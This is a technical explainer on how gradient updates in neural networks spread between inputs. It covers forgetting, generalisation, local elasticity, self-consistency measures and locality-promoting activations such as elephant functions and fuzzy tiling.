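For each network, Bengio and colleagues measured the average kernel value between examples and the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance. Given enough training images, TD agents with smaller kernel values tended to have larger gaps, but the relation was weak when the researchers pooled training sets of all sizes. Classifiers with smaller kernel values instead had smaller gaps, with a correlation above 0.9.

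The proof applies only when the kernel is exactly zero, so the result for classifiers does not contradict it. But the result does show that a smaller kernel does not always mean worse generalisation. The raw kernel also grows with the length of the gradients, and Bengio and colleagues note that overfitting networks tend to have larger weights and gradients. Training set size also strongly affected the gap, with correlations below −0.91 in almost all the experiments.

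They also studied three Atari games, with ten runs each. After an update on one state, they measured the change in loss at states up to 30 time steps before or after it. When a network learned from fixed targets, the update reduced the loss at states within about ten steps. With Q-learning, a common form of TD learning, the benefit was less than a tenth as large, and with some optimisers it turned slightly negative.

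The sign rule suggests why. In TD learning, L′ is the TD error, which is the current estimate minus its target. Neighbouring states usually look alike and have a positive kernel value, so an update on one helps the other only if their errors have the same sign. Bengio and colleagues compare two sequences of value estimates, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, with no rewards and no discounting, so each estimate's target is the next estimate. In the first sequence, every estimate is 1 below its target, so an update that raises one helps its neighbours. In the second, the errors alternate between −1 and 1, so an update that moves all the estimates together corrects only about half of them.

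Lyle and colleagues later found that many Atari agents trained by TD learning came to update their estimates much like a lookup table. They measured how much one optimisation step on each state changed the estimate for every other state, and computed the rank of the resulting matrix. The matrix has full rank for a lookup table and rank one for a model with a single weight. The rank rose during training in games with frequent rewards, but stayed low when the agents received no reward.

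Lyle and colleagues also trained fresh networks to copy the final policies of agents that had learned on ten levels of each of several video games. The copies generalised to new levels as well as the originals or better. But Lyle and colleagues add that TD learning can be more stable when updating one state has little effect on others, so the network's drift towards behaving like a lookup table is not purely harmful.

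### Forgetting as inconsistency

Under zero forgetting, any change to another prediction counts as forgetting, even if it corrects a mistake. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, argue that a measure of forgetting should not count justified changes of belief. They propose a definition that separates losing old information from gaining new information.

The test starts with the learner's predictive distribution, the probabilities it currently assigns to future observations. The learner generates training targets by sampling from its own predictions, then takes k training steps on them. If the learner doesn't model the inputs, as most classifiers don't, the inputs come from another source, such as a validation set. Repeating this gives many possible updated learners, whose predictive distributions are then averaged.

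The learner is self-consistent if this average equals its original predictive distribution. The learner generated the targets itself, so they contain no new information, and any difference between the average and the original distribution means that the learner has lost old information. Sanati and colleagues call the size of this difference the propensity to forget.

An exact Bayesian learner passes this test. It assigns a probability p(θ) to each hypothesis θ and, after an observation d, updates it to p(θ)p(d|θ)/p(d), where p(d) is the probability it had assigned to d. Averaging over observations drawn from its own predictions means multiplying by p(d) and summing over all d. The factors of p(d) cancel and the probabilities p(d|θ) sum to 1, which leaves p(θ). The learner's beliefs and predictions are therefore unchanged on average. This holds even if none of its hypotheses is true, because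 the average uses the learner's own predictions, not real data.

Real observations can change many predictions at once. Suppose a Bayesian learner thinks every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, so it gives heads a probability of 1/2 on every future flip. After one head this rises to 2/3 for every future flip, and after one tail it falls to 1/3. The average of these two predictions is still 1/2, as self-consistency requires. After ten heads in a row, the learner gives heads a probability of 11/12 on every later flip. It has generalised without forgetting anything in the self-consistency sense, but it has broken the zero-forgetting condition at every step.

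A simple gradient learner fails the test on the same coin. Suppose it stores a single probability of heads, starting at 0.5, and moves it a fifth of the way towards 1 after a head and towards 0 after a tail. Its new probability is 0.6 or 0.4, which still average 0.5. But its probability of two heads in a row goes from 0.25 to either 0.36 or 0.16, which average 0.26. The Bayesian learner's probability of two heads in a row goes from 1/3 to either 1/2 or 1/6, which still average 1/3.

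Sanati and colleagues estimated how prone neural networks are to forgetting. At various points in training, they made 1,000 copies of a network, trained each copy for 40 steps on targets that copy had generated, and compared the copies' combined predictions with the original's. They found forgetting in regression, classification, data generation and reinforcement learning, even when the training data came from an unchanging source. In a small classifier that learned two tasks in turn, forgetting rose sharply when the task changed.

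Less forgetting did not always go with better learning. On a regression task with 40 training points, higher optimiser momentum led to more forgetting, but training was fastest at a fairly high momentum of 0.9. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks forgot more than simpler models but were more accurate on validation images. Most of these experiments used very small networks and measured how quickly the training loss fell, so only the CIFAR-10 comparison is direct evidence about generalisation.

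Self-consistency does not guarantee useful learning either. Sanati and colleagues point out that a learner that never updates is self-consistent, and so is a table with unlimited memory. They also conclude that a classifier that reverses all its predictions at every step forgets nothing, because the reversals are the same in simulated and real training. But unlike zero forgetting, their definition allows a learner to generalise.

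### Limits of the proof

The proof applies only to training under zero forgetting. A network can first learn to generalise through ordinary training and then memorise later examples under zero forgetting. The function it learned first is then the starting function f₀, and its predictions for unseen inputs stay as good as they were. If f₀(x) were 0.9 sin(πx) in the sine example, the mean squared error on unseen points would stay at 0.005 instead of 0.5, but the memorised examples would not reduce it further.

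The proof also doesn't cover rules that protect only some inputs. In the earlier two-weight model, raising w₁ by 0.5 and lowering w₂ by 0.5 corrected the prediction at (1, 0) and left the one at (1, 1) unchanged, but changed the one at (0, 1). That change can be an improvement. If both weights start at zero and the true answer is 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, the prediction at (0, 1) moves from 0 to the correct −0.5, even though the model never trained on that input.

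The proof also doesn't apply when the kernel is small but not zero, because small effects from many examples can add up. Suppose the shared feature in Chatterjee and Zielinski's "real" data set had a size of 0.1 instead of 1. The kernel would then be 0.01 or −0.01 between two different examples and 1.01 between an example and itself, so fully correcting one prediction would change another by only about 1% as much. But after training on 1,000 such examples, the model's prediction for a new one would reach 91% of its target.

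## What does it mean to forbid changes only at dissimilar inputs?

Zero forgetting blocks generalisation because it forbids changes at every input other than x_t, so Lan and Mahmood relax it. They require K(x, x_t) to be close to zero only when x is dissimilar to x_t "in a certain sense", and call this property local elasticity. In a later paper on reinforcement learning, Lan and colleagues call it mild forgetting.

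The term "local elasticity" comes from He and Su, who use it for a broader property: an update changes predictions strongly at similar inputs and weakly at dissimilar ones. Mild forgetting limits the changes at dissimilar inputs but doesn't require any change at similar ones. A lookup table therefore satisfies mild forgetting, even though it doesn't generalise at all.

### An explicit version

The words "close to zero" and "dissimilar" leave three things unset: a tolerance ε, a radius r and a distance d between inputs. With these, the condition becomes

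|K(x, x_t)| ≤ ε · K(x_t, x_t) whenever d(x, x_t) ≥ r

The ratio of K(x, x_t) to K(x_t, x_t) is the change at x divided by the change at x_t. If ε is 0.01, a correction of 0.5 at x_t can change the prediction at any input outside the radius by at most 0.005. Like the one-step formula, this holds only to first order.

If ε is zero and the condition applies at every distance above zero, it is the same as zero forgetting. If r is larger than the distance between any two inputs, the condition forbids nothing. For any r above zero, a continuous network can meet the condition, because the nearby inputs whose outputs must change along with the output at x_t can all lie within r of x_t.

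The right tolerance depends on how many updates will follow. If 1,000 updates at other inputs each move a prediction by 1% of a correction in the same direction, they move it by ten corrections in total. If their directions are random, they typically move it by about a third of a correction, because the total of random changes grows with the square root of their number.

The right radius depends on how quickly the correct output changes as the input changes. Lan and colleagues varied a parameter that controls how far updates spread in networks using activation functions they had designed. The best value was about 0.1 in the Atari game Battlezone and about 1.2 in Q*bert. They had no principled way to choose it in advance.

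### A Gaussian kernel

Suppose the kernel is a Gaussian of width 1, K(x, x_t) = exp(−d²/2), where d is the ordinary distance between the inputs. A gradient step raises the prediction at x_t by 0.5. Other predictions rise by 0.5 times the kernel:

| Distance from x_t | Kernel | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.303 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.006 |

If the prediction at distance 1 was also 0.5 too low, the step removes 61% of that error without training on that input. If the prediction was already right, the step introduces an error of 0.303. At distance 3, the step does little good or harm.

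This kernel meets the explicit condition for any tolerance if the radius is large enough. A tolerance of 0.1 needs a radius of 2.15, and a tolerance of 0.001 needs 3.72. Halving the kernel's width halves both radii, but it also halves the distance over which the model generalises.

A linear model can approximate this kernel in one dimension by using bell-shaped bumps, exp(−(x − c)²), as features, with centres c spaced closely and evenly along the line. Two inputs have a large kernel value when they lie under many of the same bumps.

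### Tile coding

Reinforcement learning researchers have long used tile coding to build local updates by hand. The designer covers the input range with several grids, each shifted slightly from the others. An input falls into one tile of each grid, and the prediction is the sum of those tiles' weights. The kernel between two inputs is the number of tiles they share.

For example, suppose four grids have tiles of width 1, and each grid is shifted by 0.25 from the previous one. Two inputs 0.25 apart share three tiles, inputs 0.5 apart share two, and inputs at least 1 apart share none. A correction of 0.5 at x_t therefore changes the prediction by 0.375 at distance 0.25, by 0.25 at distance 0.5, and not at all at distance 1 or more. Because the model is linear in its weights, it meets the explicit condition exactly, with ε = 0 and r = 1.

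The drawback of tile coding is the number of tiles it needs. Each grid needs about 10 tiles to cover a range of length 10, but about 10 billion to cover a ten-dimensional cube with sides of that length. Lan and colleagues compare their method with a neural network activation function inspired by tile coding. That function applies tile coding to single numbers inside the network instead of to the whole input.

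### Which inputs count as similar

Lan and Mahmood suggest Euclidean distance as one possible measure of dissimilarity. For images, this means comparing pixels, which can give misleading results. He and Su took a large image classifier already trained on ImageNet and trained it for one gradient step on a photograph of a tabby cat. A photograph of a warplane was closer to the tabby in pixel distance (511) than a photograph of a tiger cat was (854). But the step changed the classifier's output for the tiger cat about 15 times as much as its output for the warplane, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

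He and Su then repeated the test with 50 tabby cats, 25 tiger cats and 25 warplanes. Changes were larger for the tiger cats than for the warplanes in a rank test (p = 0.0007). However, the average ratio they report of the change at the other image to the change at the tabby is lower for tiger cats (4.4) than for warplanes (6.6). A few extreme ratios could raise an average without affecting a rank test much, but they do not discuss the discrepancy.

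Similarity of meaning also affected how updates spread in an experiment by Fort and colleagues. They trained a network to sort images into 100 classes, which the data set's creators grouped into 20 superclasses of five related classes each. The training labels did not include the superclasses. A small step on one image still helped images from other classes in its superclass more than images from unrelated classes.

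Inputs that look alike can have different correct labels. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), one update on a handwritten 4 changes a network's predictions for a 9 more than its predictions for a 0, which hardly move. Mild forgetting protects the predictions for the 0, but the network is more likely to mistake the 9 for a 4. If r is large enough to exempt the 9, the condition does nothing to prevent that mistake.

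Measuring distance between the gradients themselves would avoid the problems with pixels, but it would leave the condition with little content. He and Su use the identity

2K(x, x′) = |∇f(x)|² + |∇f(x′)|² − |∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)|²

If all gradients have the same length, the kernel falls as the distance between gradients grows in any network. We can therefore learn something about a particular network only if we define distance independently of it, for example from the physical meaning of the inputs or from human judgements.

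### Room for nearly orthogonal gradients

Exempting similar inputs avoids the continuity argument but not the counting argument. If ε is zero, inputs that are all at least r apart still need mutually orthogonal gradients, so there can be no more of them than there are weights. On an interval of length 2 with r = 0.1, this limit hardly matters, because at most 21 inputs can be that far apart. But in a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 2, a grid with the same spacing has 21¹⁰ points, or about 17 trillion.

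Allowing a small positive ε makes the limit grow at least exponentially with the dimension P. Suppose N vectors in P dimensions have random signs as entries, scaled so that each vector has length 1. The overlap, or inner product, of two such vectors is typically about 1/√P, and Hoeffding's inequality shows that it exceeds ε in size with probability at most 2 · exp(−Pε²/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so if N is at most exp(Pε²/4), the probability that any overlap exceeds ε is below 1, and at least one choice of signs keeps every overlap within ε.

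With a million weights and ε = 0.01, this allows about 72 billion vectors, instead of the million that exact orthogonality allows. If overlaps of about 0.001% are acceptable, a trillion weights are enough for all 125 trillion three-word sequences in the earlier example. This shows that such gradients can exist, but not that training will produce them.

Small overlaps still add up, and the Welch bound gives the least they can add up to. For N unit vectors in P dimensions, with N greater than P, the average squared overlap between different vectors is at least

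(N − P) / (P(N − 1))

The bound follows from the N-by-N matrix of all the overlaps. Its eigenvalues sum to N, and at most P of them are non-zero. The sum of their squares equals the sum of all the squared overlaps, and it is at least N²/P, the value it takes when all P are equal. Subtracting the N squared overlaps of vectors with themselves, and dividing by the N(N − 1) remaining entries, gives the bound.

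For a million vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap is at least about 0.032. Suppose a model takes one step of equal size on each of the million inputs, with random signs. Each step moves the prediction at any other input by about 3% of a correction, but together they typically move it by about 32 corrections. If the signs happened to match those of the overlaps at one particular input, the total could reach about 32,000 corrections. Real training usually does less damage because the steps shrink as the model's errors shrink.

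The Welch bound averages over all pairs, including the pairs of similar inputs that mild forgetting exempts. Suppose the million inputs form 1,000 clusters of 1,000, with identical gradients within each cluster and orthogonal gradients between clusters. The average squared overlap then equals the Welch bound, but all of the overlap is within clusters. As long as the gradients stay fixed, updates on one cluster don't change the model's outputs on any other, however many steps it takes. But the model also can't learn different corrections for two inputs in the same cluster.

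### Local elasticity in ordinary networks

He and Su used two measures to test whether the effect of an update falls with distance in ordinary networks. The relative measure divides the size of the change in the prediction at x′ by the size of the change at x, the input used for the update. The kernel measure divides the drop in the prediction at x′ by the learning rate times L′, which gives approximately K(x, x′) and keeps its sign.

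He and Su's first synthetic data set consists of two curves that wind around a torus, a ring-shaped surface, and their second consists of two nested, folded boxes. On each, a network with 40,960 hidden ReLU neurons learned to tell the two shapes apart. He and Su compared the relative measure with geodesic distance, the distance between two points along the curve or surface instead of straight through space. They also tested linear networks of the same size.

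| Data set | ReLU network | Linear network |
|---|---|---|
| Torus curves | −0.97 | −0.48 |
| Folded boxes | −0.92 | −0.14 |

The figures are correlations between distance and relative change. The effect of an update fell steadily with distance in the ReLU networks, but the relation was much weaker in the linear networks. A network with sigmoid activations, which rise smoothly from 0 to 1, had a correlation of −0.99 on the torus curves.

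He and Su explain the difference by counting neurons. In a wide two-layer ReLU network with random weights, where only the hidden layer learns, the ratio of the change at x′ to the change at x is approximately

(x · x′ + 1) / (|x|² + 1) × (share of the neurons active on x that are also active on x′)

A linear network has only the first factor. In a ReLU network, an inactive neuron has a zero derivative, so the update reaches x′ only through neurons active on both inputs. With random normal weights, the share of such neurons is 1 − θ/180°, where θ is the angle between the two inputs after appending a 1 to each for the bias.

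The points (8, 0, 1) and (−8, 0, 1), for example, are on opposite sides of one of the torus curves. The first factor is −0.94, so in a linear network the output at the far point changes almost as much as the output at the updated point, in the opposite direction. The angle is about 160°, so only 11% of the neurons active on one point are active on the other, and the ratio in the ReLU network is about −0.10.

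Evidence from real images was weaker. He and Su mixed images of two kinds, such as the digits 5 and 8, gave them all one label, and trained a network to tell them from a set of other images. They recorded how much a step on each image changed the predictions for the rest, then used these changes to sort the mixture into two groups. If updates are local, the groups should match the two kinds. With the relative measure and a two-layer network, this sorted 89% of 5s and 9s correctly but only 50% of 3s and 5s, no better than chance. On photographs from CIFAR-10, no version they tested exceeded 63% for any pair of classes.

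### Why ordinary networks can still forget

Lan and Mahmood accept that nonlinear networks are locally elastic in general, but they found the effect too weak to prevent forgetting. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 200 points of the curve sin(πx), one at a time from x = 0 to x = 2, using each point once. With four common activation functions, the final mean squared error was between 0.45 and 0.47, compared with 0.5 for predicting 0 everywhere. Plots of the kernel showed that an update affected the whole interval, and the learned function moved roughly like a straight line.

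The two results are compatible because a correlation measures how closely the changes follow a straight line as distance grows, not how small they become. If the relative change fell evenly from 1 at the nearest input to 0.8 at the farthest, the correlation would be −1, but every prediction would move by at least 80% of the correction. On the torus curves, the average relative change was 0.44 for He and Su's ReLU network and 0.68 for the linear one. The ReLU network's updates were more local, but they still moved predictions by almost half the correction on average.

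The shape of the data also matters. Points on the torus curves lie in all directions around the centre, so distant points activate different neurons, unlike points between 0 and 2 on a line. By He and Su's formula, a step at x = 1 changes the prediction at x = 0 by 0.38 times the change at x = 1, and the prediction at x = 2 by 1.35 times that change. Lan and Mahmood's networks also trained their output layer, so these ratios are only a rough guide, but they suggest why a ReLU network can look local on one data set and global on another.

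The order of the examples also made the sine test harder. Once the stream passed x = 1, the network received no more examples from the first half of the curve, so nothing corrected the errors that later updates caused there. If the examples arrive in random order, later ones can correct such errors.

### When locality appears during training

Researchers disagree about how locality changes as a network learns. Deng, He and Su (2021), in *Toward Better Generalization Bounds with Locally Elastic Stability*, report that locality is absent in a newly initialised classifier and becomes pronounced only after several passes through the training data. They took very small steps on single CIFAR-10 images at different stages of training and measured the average change in loss for each pair of classes. In a separate analysis of a trained network, they estimated that removing one plane image from the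 training set changed the loss on other planes about seven times as much as the loss on cats.

He and Su's clustering results also suggest that training increases locality. Their method separated 5s from 8s with 76% accuracy when it started from trained weights, but only 51% when it started from random ones.

Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets*, found the opposite in regression, where a network predicts a number instead of a class. They trained a five-layer network to add up the absolute values of 50 random inputs. He and Su's relative measure was lowest early in training, which means updates were most local then. It rose quickly while the error was falling fast, and then stayed high.

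For image classification, Dan and colleagues replaced the change in output with the KL divergence between the old and new class probabilities. During training on the SVHN and CIFAR-10 data sets, the effect of an update on images of the same class stayed fairly steady, while its effect on other classes shrank. The classifiers therefore became more local, in agreement with Deng and colleagues. He and Su's original measure did not show this difference between classes.

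Part of that contrast may come from using KL divergence, which for small changes grows with the square of the change in probability. If two images start with similar probabilities and an update changes one image's probabilities a tenth as much as the other's, its KL divergence will be about a hundredth as large. Differences between classes therefore look larger in KL divergence than in the probabilities themselves.

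Fort and colleagues found that, even at the start of training, an update on one image helped other images of the same class. But this result doesn't require the kernel to be local. In a classifier with one output, two images of the same class need that output to move in the same direction, so an update on one helps the other whenever the kernel value between them is positive, even if the kernel is equally large for every pair of images.

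These experiments don't settle whether the kernel generally becomes more local as networks learn. They measure changes in predictions, probabilities or losses, which can behave differently, and the regression result comes from one kind of synthetic data.

### Orthogonal tasks and low noise

Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026) prove in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* that a network can learn a sequence of tasks with little forgetting while performing well on new examples from each task. The training uses ordinary gradient descent, stores no old examples, and adds no protection for old tasks.

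Each task has four clusters of inputs. The two centred at μ and −μ have the label 1, and the two centred at ν and −ν have the label −1, where ν is at right angles to μ. No straight boundary can separate the labels, so the network has to be nonlinear. Cluster centres from different tasks are also at right angles.

The network has one wide hidden layer with the activation function z²/2, and only the hidden weights learn. For random initial weights, a short calculation gives its kernel as approximately

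K(x, x′) ≈ (x · x′)²

The kernel is therefore zero between the cluster centres of different tasks, so learning one task has no first-order effect on the predictions at another task's centres. Within a task, the kernel is as large between μ and −μ as between μ and itself, so a correction at one centre carries over fully to the other. The kernel is zero between μ and ν, which have different labels.

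Euclidean distance would give the wrong grouping here. If all the centres are at distance 1 from the origin, μ and −μ are 2 apart, while μ and ν are about 1.41 apart. An update at μ should change the prediction at −μ, the farther point, but not at ν, as it does with this kernel.

Individual inputs also contain random noise, so inputs from different tasks are not exactly orthogonal. Taheri and colleagues assume that the noise in any one direction is smaller than the distance from the origin to a cluster centre, by a factor that grows slowly with the number of input dimensions D. Their bound on forgetting, measured as the rise in an old task's training loss, is the sum of three terms, which come from the limited number of examples, the noise within clusters, and the network's limited width. More training examples for later tasks reduce forgetting of earlier ones, because the noise in those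 examples averages out.

For M tasks with D-dimensional inputs, the guarantee requires roughly D²M examples per task and D⁸M⁴ hidden neurons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Two tasks with ten-dimensional inputs would require about 1.6 billion neurons. The experiments used far smaller networks and still showed the predicted trends. Widening the network from 100 to 10,000 neurons reduced forgetting, but nearly all of the improvement came before 1,000.

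The proof also requires training to stop early, while the weights are still close to their starting values and the kernel has barely changed. In an experiment with six tasks, Taheri and colleagues increased the number of steps per task from 2,000 to 4,000. With longer training, the loss on the first task was lower just after the network had learned it, but rose more as the network trained on later tasks and ended up higher than with shorter training.

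## Can a network be built so that its updates stay local?

Tile coding keeps updates local because a designer fixes the features in advance, but it needs too many tiles when inputs have many dimensions. A neural network learns its own features, so researchers have tried to build locality into the network itself. A long-standing approach is a sparse representation, in which most features are zero for any given input. Lan and Mahmood argue that sparsity is enough to keep updates local when the features are fixed, but not when the network learns them, and they designed an activation function to keep updates local in that case.

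### Sparse representations with fixed features

In a linear model with fixed features, the kernel is φ(x) · φ(x_t), so a feature contributes only if it is non-zero for both inputs. Suppose there are 1,000 binary features, and ten of them, chosen at random, are active for each input. Two inputs then share no active features about 90% of the time, and share 0.1 on average. The kernel between an input and itself is 10, so correcting the prediction for one input changes the prediction for another by 1% as much on average.

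Sparse features keep updates local only if the active features differ between inputs. If every input switched on the same ten features, the vectors would be just as sparse, but each correction would carry over fully to every other input. *Fuzzy Tiling Activations* (Pan, Banman and White, 2019) therefore tracks how many of an input's active features are also active for other inputs.

### The kernel when the network learns its features

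Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ_j u_j σ(z_j), where z_j = v_j · x + b_j is the input to hidden unit j and σ is the activation function. Write z_t,j for the value of z_j at x_t. Each unit has three sets of weights, and each set adds a term to the kernel:

| Weights | Gradient of f at x | Contribution to K(x, x_t) |
|---|---|---|
| u_j | σ(z_j) | σ(z_j) σ(z_t,j) |
| v_j | u_j σ′(z_j) x | u_j² σ′(z_j) σ′(z_t,j) (x · x_t) |
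| b_j | u_j σ′(z_j) | u_j² σ′(z_j) σ′(z_t,j) |

Adding these up over all the units gives

K(x, x_t) = Σ_j σ(z_j) σ(z_t,j) + (x · x_t + 1) Σ_j u_j² σ′(z_j) σ′(z_t,j)

The first sum is the overlap between the two representations, as in the linear model. The second sum appears because the network also learns its features, and it depends on the activation function's slopes, not its values.

The published version of this formula contains a mistake. Lan and Mahmood's proof, which Lan and colleagues repeat, reaches the expression above, but its last step moves the output weights outside the sum and multiplies by uᵀu, the sum of all the u_j². This doubles the second term for two units with u = (1, 1), and multiplies it by 1,000 for 1,000 units whose output weights are equal in size. The published sum can also be zero when the correct one is not. If the products of slopes are 1 and −1 and u = (1,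 2), the correct sum is 1 − 4 = −3, but the published one is zero.

The conclusion still holds after the correction. It requires only that the second term can be non-zero when the first is zero, and that the second term is zero when every product of slopes is zero. Both conditions are true of the original and corrected formulas.

Lan and colleagues use tanh to show that the first term can be zero when the second is not. Suppose a single tanh unit has u = v = 1 and b = 0, and the inputs are 0 and 1. Since tanh(0) = 0, the representations don't overlap. But the slopes are 1 and 0.42, so the kernel between them is 0.42. The kernel between the input 1 and itself is 0.93, so correcting the prediction at 1 also moves the prediction at 0, by 45% as much.

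The argument is weaker for ReLU units, because inactive ones have zero slope, so both terms are zero when the representations don't overlap. A small overlap can still make the second term large. If ten ReLU units each output 0.01 on both inputs, the first term is only 0.001, but the products of their slopes add up to 10.

In deeper networks, updates can also interfere through the weights of earlier layers. With one hidden layer, each unit has its own v_j and b_j, so the kernel multiplies slopes only within the same unit. In a deeper network, the units of the last hidden layer all depend on the weights of earlier layers, so the kernel also includes products of one unit's slope at x and a different unit's slope at x_t. An update on x_t can therefore change the output at x even if no unit in the last hidden layer responds to both inputs.

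### Elephant activation functions

Lan and Mahmood wanted an activation function whose value and slope are both close to zero over most of its range. They called theirs the elephant function, partly after the saying that an elephant never forgets. In the later version by Lan and colleagues, it is

Elephant(x) = h / (1 + |x/a|^d)

The function is a bump of height h, centred on zero. The width a is the distance from the centre at which the output falls to half its height, and d sets how steeply it falls. The values below are for h = 1, a = 0.08 and d = 8, the settings for the sine experiment.

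| Input to the unit | Output | Size of slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.996 | 0.78 |
| 0.08 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.16 | 0.004 | 0.19 |
| 0.32 | 0.00002 | 0.0004 |

The bump's slope is large only near its two edges. An update on one input therefore changes the network's output for another through a unit's incoming weights only if both inputs put that unit near an edge. It does so through the unit's output weight only if both inputs put the unit inside the bump.

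To compare activation functions, the two papers measure the share of the interval from −C to C where a function is within ε of zero, then let C grow to infinity and ε shrink to zero. The elephant function scores 1 for both its value and its slope. ReLU scores a half for both, while tanh scores 0 for its value and 1 for its slope.

This measure ignores width, so it is a poor guide to how a function behaves in a real network. An elephant function with a = 1,000 also scores 1, although it would be almost flat over any range of inputs likely to occur in a network. The slope of tanh scores 1 too, although it is at least 0.42 everywhere between −1 and 1. Locality depends on how wide the bump is compared with the spread of the unit's inputs. Other narrow bumps, such as a Gaussian, also have sparse values and slopes.

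### The theorem and its reach

Lan and Mahmood prove that the kernel between x and x_t is exactly zero in the limit of infinite d if |v_j · (x − x_t)| is greater than 2a for every hidden unit j.

As d goes to infinity, the elephant function with h = 1 becomes a rectangle, equal to 1 between −a and a and 0 outside. The biases cancel, so z_j − z_t,j = v_j · (x − x_t). If z_j and z_t,j differ by more than 2a, at least one of them lies outside the rectangle, where the function's value and slope are both zero, so unit j adds nothing to either term of the kernel. If this is true of every unit, the whole kernel is zero.

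The condition is very hard to meet because it applies to every unit. In the sine experiment, a is 0.08, each v_j starts as a random number between −1 and 1, and inputs are at most 2 apart. Even for the two most distant inputs, all 1,000 units would need |v_j| above 0.08. Each unit has a 92% chance of that, so the chance that all of them do is 0.92¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻³⁷. For inputs 0.16 apart or less, the condition cannot be met.

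The condition is also stricter than it needs to be, because a unit that is off for both inputs causes no forgetting, however close together the inputs are. With rectangular units and the experiment's initial weights and biases, each input switches on about 36 of the 1,000 units. Two inputs a distance δ apart share a fraction of about a/δ of those units, provided δ is at least 2a. They share 8% (about three units) at a distance of 1, and 4% at a distance of 2. The initial kernel is therefore fairly local, but it doesn't fall to zero as it does in the theorem.

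A more serious problem with the limit is that gradient descent cannot change the hidden weights, because a rectangle has zero slope everywhere except at its two edges, where it jumps. Only the output weights change, so the network becomes a linear model with fixed on-off features, much like tile coding with randomly placed tiles. In the theorem, the extra term that comes from learning features disappears because the network cannot learn them. With a finite d, such as 8, gradient descent can change the hidden weights, but the theorem no longer applies.

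The formula also suggests why the width a is hard to choose. Lan and Mahmood draw the weights into a unit with n inputs at random between −1/√n and 1/√n. For two input vectors a distance D apart, v_j · (x − x_t) is then typically about D/√(3n) in size. At a distance of 1, this is 0.58 with one input but only 0.058 with 100, so a width that separates input vectors in one network may not separate them in another. Lan and Mahmood report that the best width seems to depend on the number of inputs and on the data.

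### Fuzzy tiling activations

Pan and colleagues had already run into zero slopes with their tiling activation, which divides the range of a hidden unit's input into tiles and returns a one-hot vector marking the tile that the input falls in. With four tiles between 0 and 1, an input of 0.3 becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). A small change in the input usually leaves this vector the same, so the slope is zero and gradient descent can't use it to adjust the weights that produce the input.

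Their solution, the fuzzy tiling activation, also partly activates nearby tiles. If this reaches tiles up to 0.25 away, an input of 0.3 becomes (0.95, 1, 0.8, 0). The first and third entries now change as the input moves, which gives the hidden weights a gradient. If η is the reach and δ is the width of a tile, at most 2⌊η/δ⌋ + 3 entries are non-zero, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Pan and colleagues set η equal to δ and used 20 tiles, so at most five entries could be active.

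This design makes the representation sparse, but not the gradients of the hidden weights. All 20 entries depend on the same input z, and therefore on the same incoming weights. Two inputs in distant tiles share no output weights, but both still produce gradients on those incoming weights. An elephant unit has almost no gradient on its incoming weights unless its input is near an edge of the bump.

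Fuzzy tiling still helped considerably in experiments. Pan and colleagues trained networks on a slowly drifting stream of inputs and varied how strongly successive inputs were correlated, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error of ReLU networks began to rise at about 0.5, while networks with fuzzy tiling got only slightly worse above 0.9.

They also tested deep Q-networks (DQN), agents that use a neural network to estimate the value of each possible action. DQN normally needs a target network, a delayed copy of the network that keeps the learning targets steady. With fuzzy tiling, agents learned faster without the target network in three of four simple control tasks.

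The exception was LunarLander, where the tiles covered too wide a range. Ranges of ±0.1 and ±1 worked well, but ±10 and ±20 put many inputs in the same tiles and worked poorly. A range of ±0.01 also worked poorly, even though overlap between inputs was low. Pan and colleagues suggest that the agent generalised too little. Another possible cause is that such a narrow range leaves many inputs outside it, and those inputs get no gradient.

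### Learning a sine curve from a stream

Elephant functions did best on the test that ordinary networks had failed, which was to learn sin(πx) from 200 points presented in order from x = 0 to x = 2. Lan and colleagues updated the network ten times on each point using Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. They then measured the mean squared error on 1,000 evenly spaced inputs, averaged over five runs.

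| Network | Error |
|---|---|
| Always predicting 0 | 0.5 |
| ReLU | 0.473 |
| Sigmoid | 0.458 |
| ELU | 0.452 |
| Tanh | 0.446 |
| Sparse-representation network | 0.406 |
| Elephant | 0.008 |

The sparse-representation network used ordinary activation functions and a training penalty that pushed most activations towards zero. It did only slightly better than the others. Plots of the elephant network's kernel showed a narrow peak around the current input.

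The task requires little generalisation, because the training points are only about 0.01 apart. A lookup table with one cell around each of 200 evenly spaced points would have an error of about 0.00004, roughly 1/200 of the elephant network's. The experiment shows that elephant networks can retain what they learn from a stream, but it barely tests whether they can predict outputs far from their training data.

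The comparison also changed more than the activation function. Elephant units started with biases spread evenly between about −2.2 and 2.2, while all other units started with zero biases. A ReLU unit with zero bias is either on or off for the whole interval between x = 0 and x = 2, so the ReLU network started out as a straight line there. With its initial weights, a plain gradient step at x = 1 moves the prediction at x = 2 about twice as far as the prediction at x = 1. Spreading the biases would have given ReLU units different switching points and might have made their updates more local. The researchers also tuned the width and the bias spread for the elephant network, but only the learning rate for the networks with ordinary activations.

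The kernel formula assumes plain gradient descent, so using Adam also affects the theory. Suppose two inputs have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1). These are orthogonal, so a plain step on one input has no first-order effect on the other. If the optimiser doubles the step for the second weight, the products no longer cancel and the other input's prediction changes. Gradients with no non-zero entries in common stay orthogonal under this rescaling, because every product is still zero. Van Deventer and Bosman (2024), in *Distal Interference*, recommend gradients that are sparse as well as orthogonal partly for this reason. Adam can still cause some forgetting, since its momentum keeps moving weights for a while after their gradients become zero.

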